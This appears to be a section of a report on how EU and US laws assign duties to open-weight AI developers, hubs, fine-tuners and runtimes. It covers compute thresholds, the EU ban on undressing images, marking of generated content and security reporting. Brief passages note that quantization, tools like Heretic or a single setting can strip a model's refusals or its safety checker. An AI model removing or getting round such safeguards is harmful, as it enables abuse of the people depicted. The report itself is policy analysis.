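Hugging Face and Civitai made most of the removals described above under their own rules or under pressure from payment companies. Developers, maintainers and hubs also have legal duties, several of which began in the second half of 2026. The broadest duties come from the European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Both laws can apply to companies outside the EU that supply people inside it.

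### What open-weight developers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A set of weights is a model, and it becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. A provider is whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system for something other than personal, non-professional purposes.

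The European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The developer of such a model normally has four duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
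- publish a summary of the training data

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two. To qualify for the exemption, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, they must also publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, and they can't make money from it. Uploading a model to a public hub doesn't count as making money.

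The exemption removes the duty to inform downstream companies, even though OpenAI and others expect those companies to add safeguards. Published usage information may fill the gap, but the Act doesn't explicitly require that information to describe how the model behaves after quantization or without its system prompt.

The EU requires a public summary of training data even for open models. NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K3 listed the training data as undisclosed, so Moonshot AI would need to have published a summary elsewhere to comply.

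Developers of models with "systemic risk" get no open-source exemption. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These are the Act's most direct duties on model safety, and they apply to very few of the three million models on Hugging Face.

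### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold.

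Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token, which includes running the model and adjusting its parameters. The original training therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

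If the developer didn't publish enough to estimate this figure, a modifier uses a fixed threshold instead. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives that threshold as a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The table treats the example as an ordinary model.

| Tokens used in the modification | Compute | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
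|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | No | No |
| 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |

Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of customer-service records falls below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. Oddly, as the middle row shows, the same work can make someone a provider solely because the original developer kept the training figures secret.

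Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety, because quantization and tools like Heretic can weaken refusals with very little of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with the one-third compute threshold. Because that threshold is only indicative, a lawyer could still argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes.

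A modifier who crosses the threshold mainly has to document the modification. The threshold makes sense for paperwork, since a small fine-tune doesn't need a new copyright policy, but it gives regulators very little power over models whose refusals have been removed.

### Tools and components

The AI Act says even less about quantizers, fine-tuning libraries and runtimes. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

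This duty doesn't apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The same regulation requires the original provider of a system to help anyone who turns it into a high-risk one, for example by telling them about known failures. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in the documentation that nobody should make the system high-risk, which leaves all the work to anyone who does.

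### The ban on systems that undress people

The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

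A provider breaks the law by supplying a system intended for this purpose. A provider can also break it by supplying a general image editor if making such images is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The usual open-source exemption doesn't apply to either kind of system.

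The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, output filters and a way for people to report abuse. Providers don't have to use all of them, but they must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass the ones they choose. A developer could disable the Stable Diffusion safety checker, for example, with one setting. That hardly seems a "significant technical modification", so a removable filter may not be enough by itself. When regulators decide what corrections are reasonable after misuse, they should also consider how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

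| Who | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Someone who offers an undressing app | Yes |
| A Space's owner whose image editor undresses people on request | Probably, if the Space has no adequate safeguards |
| A developer who publishes only the weights of a general image model | Unclear |
| A hub that stores other people's models | Apparently not |
| A person who makes an image at home for private purposes | Probably not, though criminal law may apply |

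A Space combines a model with an interface, so it is fairly clearly an AI system. Most of the popular image editors that AI Forensics tested undressed a woman on request, which is strong evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. The owner's best defence may be that the Space is a hobby. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that placing a system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the system is free. But the ban also covers "putting into service" a system, and the Act's definition of that doesn't mention commercial activity.

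Weights without an interface are harder to classify. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, argues that a person who fine-tunes an open image model, or makes an add-on for one, to undress people counts as a provider, but also says it isn't obvious that the ban covers distributing the weights themselves. The strongest argument for excluding them is that the ban refers to systems throughout, while the AI Act has separate rules for models. But an add-on that works in any standard image program needs no technical skill to use, and exempting it would leave a very large gap.

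The ban prohibits placing a system on the market (making it available there for the first time), putting it into service, and using it. It doesn't mention hubs, and a hub that passes on somebody else's upload doesn't obviously do any of these. Hugging Face has a weaker case with Spaces, because it runs them on its own servers, but it can argue that each owner decides what the Space does. In July, Stan reported the criticism that the ban would miss the tools upstream, and the final text does little to address it.

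Hubs still have duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. They must let people report illegal content, and if they know about such content and don't act quickly, they can lose their protection from liability. The law sets no fixed deadline for removal, and its strictest rules cover only the largest platforms.

Alexandersson says that private individuals can't use AI to make these images either. This is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and the July amendments didn't change that. Someone who makes such a picture of a classmate may well be breaking a national criminal law instead.

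The Commission may clear up some of these questions. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. For now, providers have to interpret the ban themselves, and violations carry a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) says the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies. A startup with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000.

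The ban has had little visible effect so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites should be the easy cases because they advertise what they do.

### Marking generated content

The AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. It covers text as well as images, and the Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to it.

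The provider is much less clear when someone runs an open model at home. A runtime's maintainers can say that they supply only a component, and the model's developer can say that weights can't apply most watermarks by themselves, which leaves the application's maker as the remaining candidate. InvokeAI, which leaves its watermark off by default, looks more like a complete system than llama.cpp's core library does. The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, and application makers will probably rely on that limit for short texts.

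### The Cyber Resilience Act and runtime projects

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include most software that companies sell or otherwise supply as a business. The duties it imposes depend on whether a project has a manufacturer, a steward or neither. Because the rules concern security, they wouldn't require a runtime's maintainers to do anything about a model that gives harmful advice.

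A manufacturer develops a product and markets it under its own name. An "open-source software steward" is an organisation other than the manufacturer, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. Individual volunteers can't be stewards because the definition covers only legal entities. CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA* adds that the Act doesn't cover a hobby project with no revenue, paid support, sponsored roadmap or commercial licence.

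Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* says the first warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the problem. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

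Stewards share part of this duty. Their reporting rules also took effect in September, and their other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*. They must report exploited flaws only to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. From 2027 they must also have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators can't fine them for breaking the rules.

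No regulator appears to have classified the main runtimes yet. Their organisations suggest these likely answers:

| Project | Organisation behind it | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | PyTorch Foundation | Steward |
| A commercial product that includes vLLM | The company that sells it | Manufacturer |
| llama.cpp | Hugging Face, which employs the core team | Steward, or manufacturer if Hugging Face makes money from it |
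| Ollama | Ollama, a company | Manufacturer, if it makes money from the program |
| A volunteer's fork of any of these | Nobody | None |

Hugging Face's purchase of llama.cpp's team may therefore have changed the project's legal position more than it changed the project's security policy. The company could have to report an exploited flaw within a day, even if that policy treats the affected code as out of scope.

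The reporting rule would probably not have helped with the flaws that Cyera found, because there is no public evidence that attackers were using them. The rules that start in December 2027 would matter more, because they will require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and tell users what each security update fixes. If Ollama counts as a manufacturer, it could no longer ship a fix like the one for its memory leak without telling users that the update was urgent.

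The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the guidance covers open-source software. Under a recital in the Act, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself amount to supplying it on the market, so a hub has no duties under the Act for most of what its users upload.

### Removal and disclosure in the United States

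The US Take It Down Act sets a removal deadline for platforms, which the EU lacks. Since 19 May 2026, a covered platform has had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. According to Harlan, Jo and Crockett's *Mapping the Burden*, covered platforms include public websites and apps that mainly host user content.

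Hugging Face and Civitai probably fit that description, but the removal duty applies to images. A woman who finds an explicit sample picture of herself on a model's page can demand that the site remove it within two days. She can't use the same request to have the model that made it removed, even though the model can produce more pictures.

Harlan and colleagues also find it unclear what the law requires of companies that build image-making tools but don't host users' content. Its criminal penalties cover publishing these images or threatening to, but not making them in private, which is a crime in the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia. The law therefore requires little of developers and runtime maintainers.

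The law may also encourage platforms to remove too much. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, points out that it has no safeguard against false complaints and protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith. That risk seems smaller for a sexual picture of a private person than for political satire.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to regulating models. It applies to developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the generator's output and offer a free tool for detecting that output. If they license the generator, the contract must require the licensee to keep the disclosure working. Developers who learn that a licensee has removed the disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking it would achieve little once the weights were on the licensee's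 computer.

Assembly Bill 853, which amended the law in October 2025, delayed these duties from January to 2 August 2026. It also added a rule for websites that offer the code or weights of generative systems for download. From 1 January 2027, they must not knowingly offer a system that does not include the required disclosures.

This is the only rule described here that directly restricts which models a hub may offer. It could be hard to apply, because a disclosure such as SDXL's watermark often comes from the surrounding software rather than the weights. The word "knowingly" also gives hubs a reason not to test the models they host.

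### Duties by layer

| Layer | Model safety and marking | Security | Content removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and data summary; risk testing for the largest models; disclosures in California for popular generators | None for most weights on their own | None |
| Hub | California's hosting rule from January 2027 | None for most uploads | 48 hours for images in the US; no fixed deadline in the EU |
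| Quantizer | None in most cases | None for a hobbyist | None |
| Fine-tuner | Documentation above the compute threshold; possibly the EU ban, if made for undressing people | None for a hobbyist | None |
| Runtime or library | None in most cases | Exploited flaws, if it has a manufacturer or steward | None |
| Application or Space | EU ban and marking rule | Exploited flaws, if it has a manufacturer | Depends on whether it hosts users' content |

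These laws place almost no duties on hobbyists who quantize models or on volunteers who maintain a runtime or library without an organisation behind them. They also create no general duty to check that a model still refuses harmful requests after someone has quantized or fine-tuned it. The EU's ban comes closest, but it covers only sexual images and applies to the finished system.

### Who the exemptions protect

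Supporters of the exemptions worry that if publishing code carried the risk of a large fine, some volunteer maintainers would stop, leaving mostly companies with legal departments. A person who maintains a quantizer in the evenings, for example, can't hire a lawyer or test every model that other people convert with it. CRA Experts writes that the Cyber Resilience Act has caused the open-source community more anxiety than any other recent EU regulation, but considers most of that anxiety misplaced because hobby projects are exempt.

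Critics answer that the exemptions may each be reasonable but together leave nobody responsible. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also want hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to be legally required to check for abuse and liable for failing to prevent it.

Researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Of those 50, only eight had manipulated sexual images online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that placed their name or picture beside an undressing tool. This is a good argument for duties on websites and the companies that serve them, but a much weaker one for duties on runtimes, because the researchers didn't trace which software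 had made the images.

The case for protecting volunteers is strong, but the AI Act's exemption for tools also benefits others. It depends mainly on the licence, so Hugging Face's paid staff can probably rely on it for Transformers much as a hobbyist can for a weekend project. A regulator could object that the company makes money from related services, but it would take a dispute to settle that question.

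The Cyber Resilience Act gives light duties to the organisation behind a project and none to its individual contributors. For model safety, lawmakers could similarly require the PyTorch Foundation or Hugging Face to document which of a model's safeguards their software drops, while requiring nothing of someone who sends in a bug fix.
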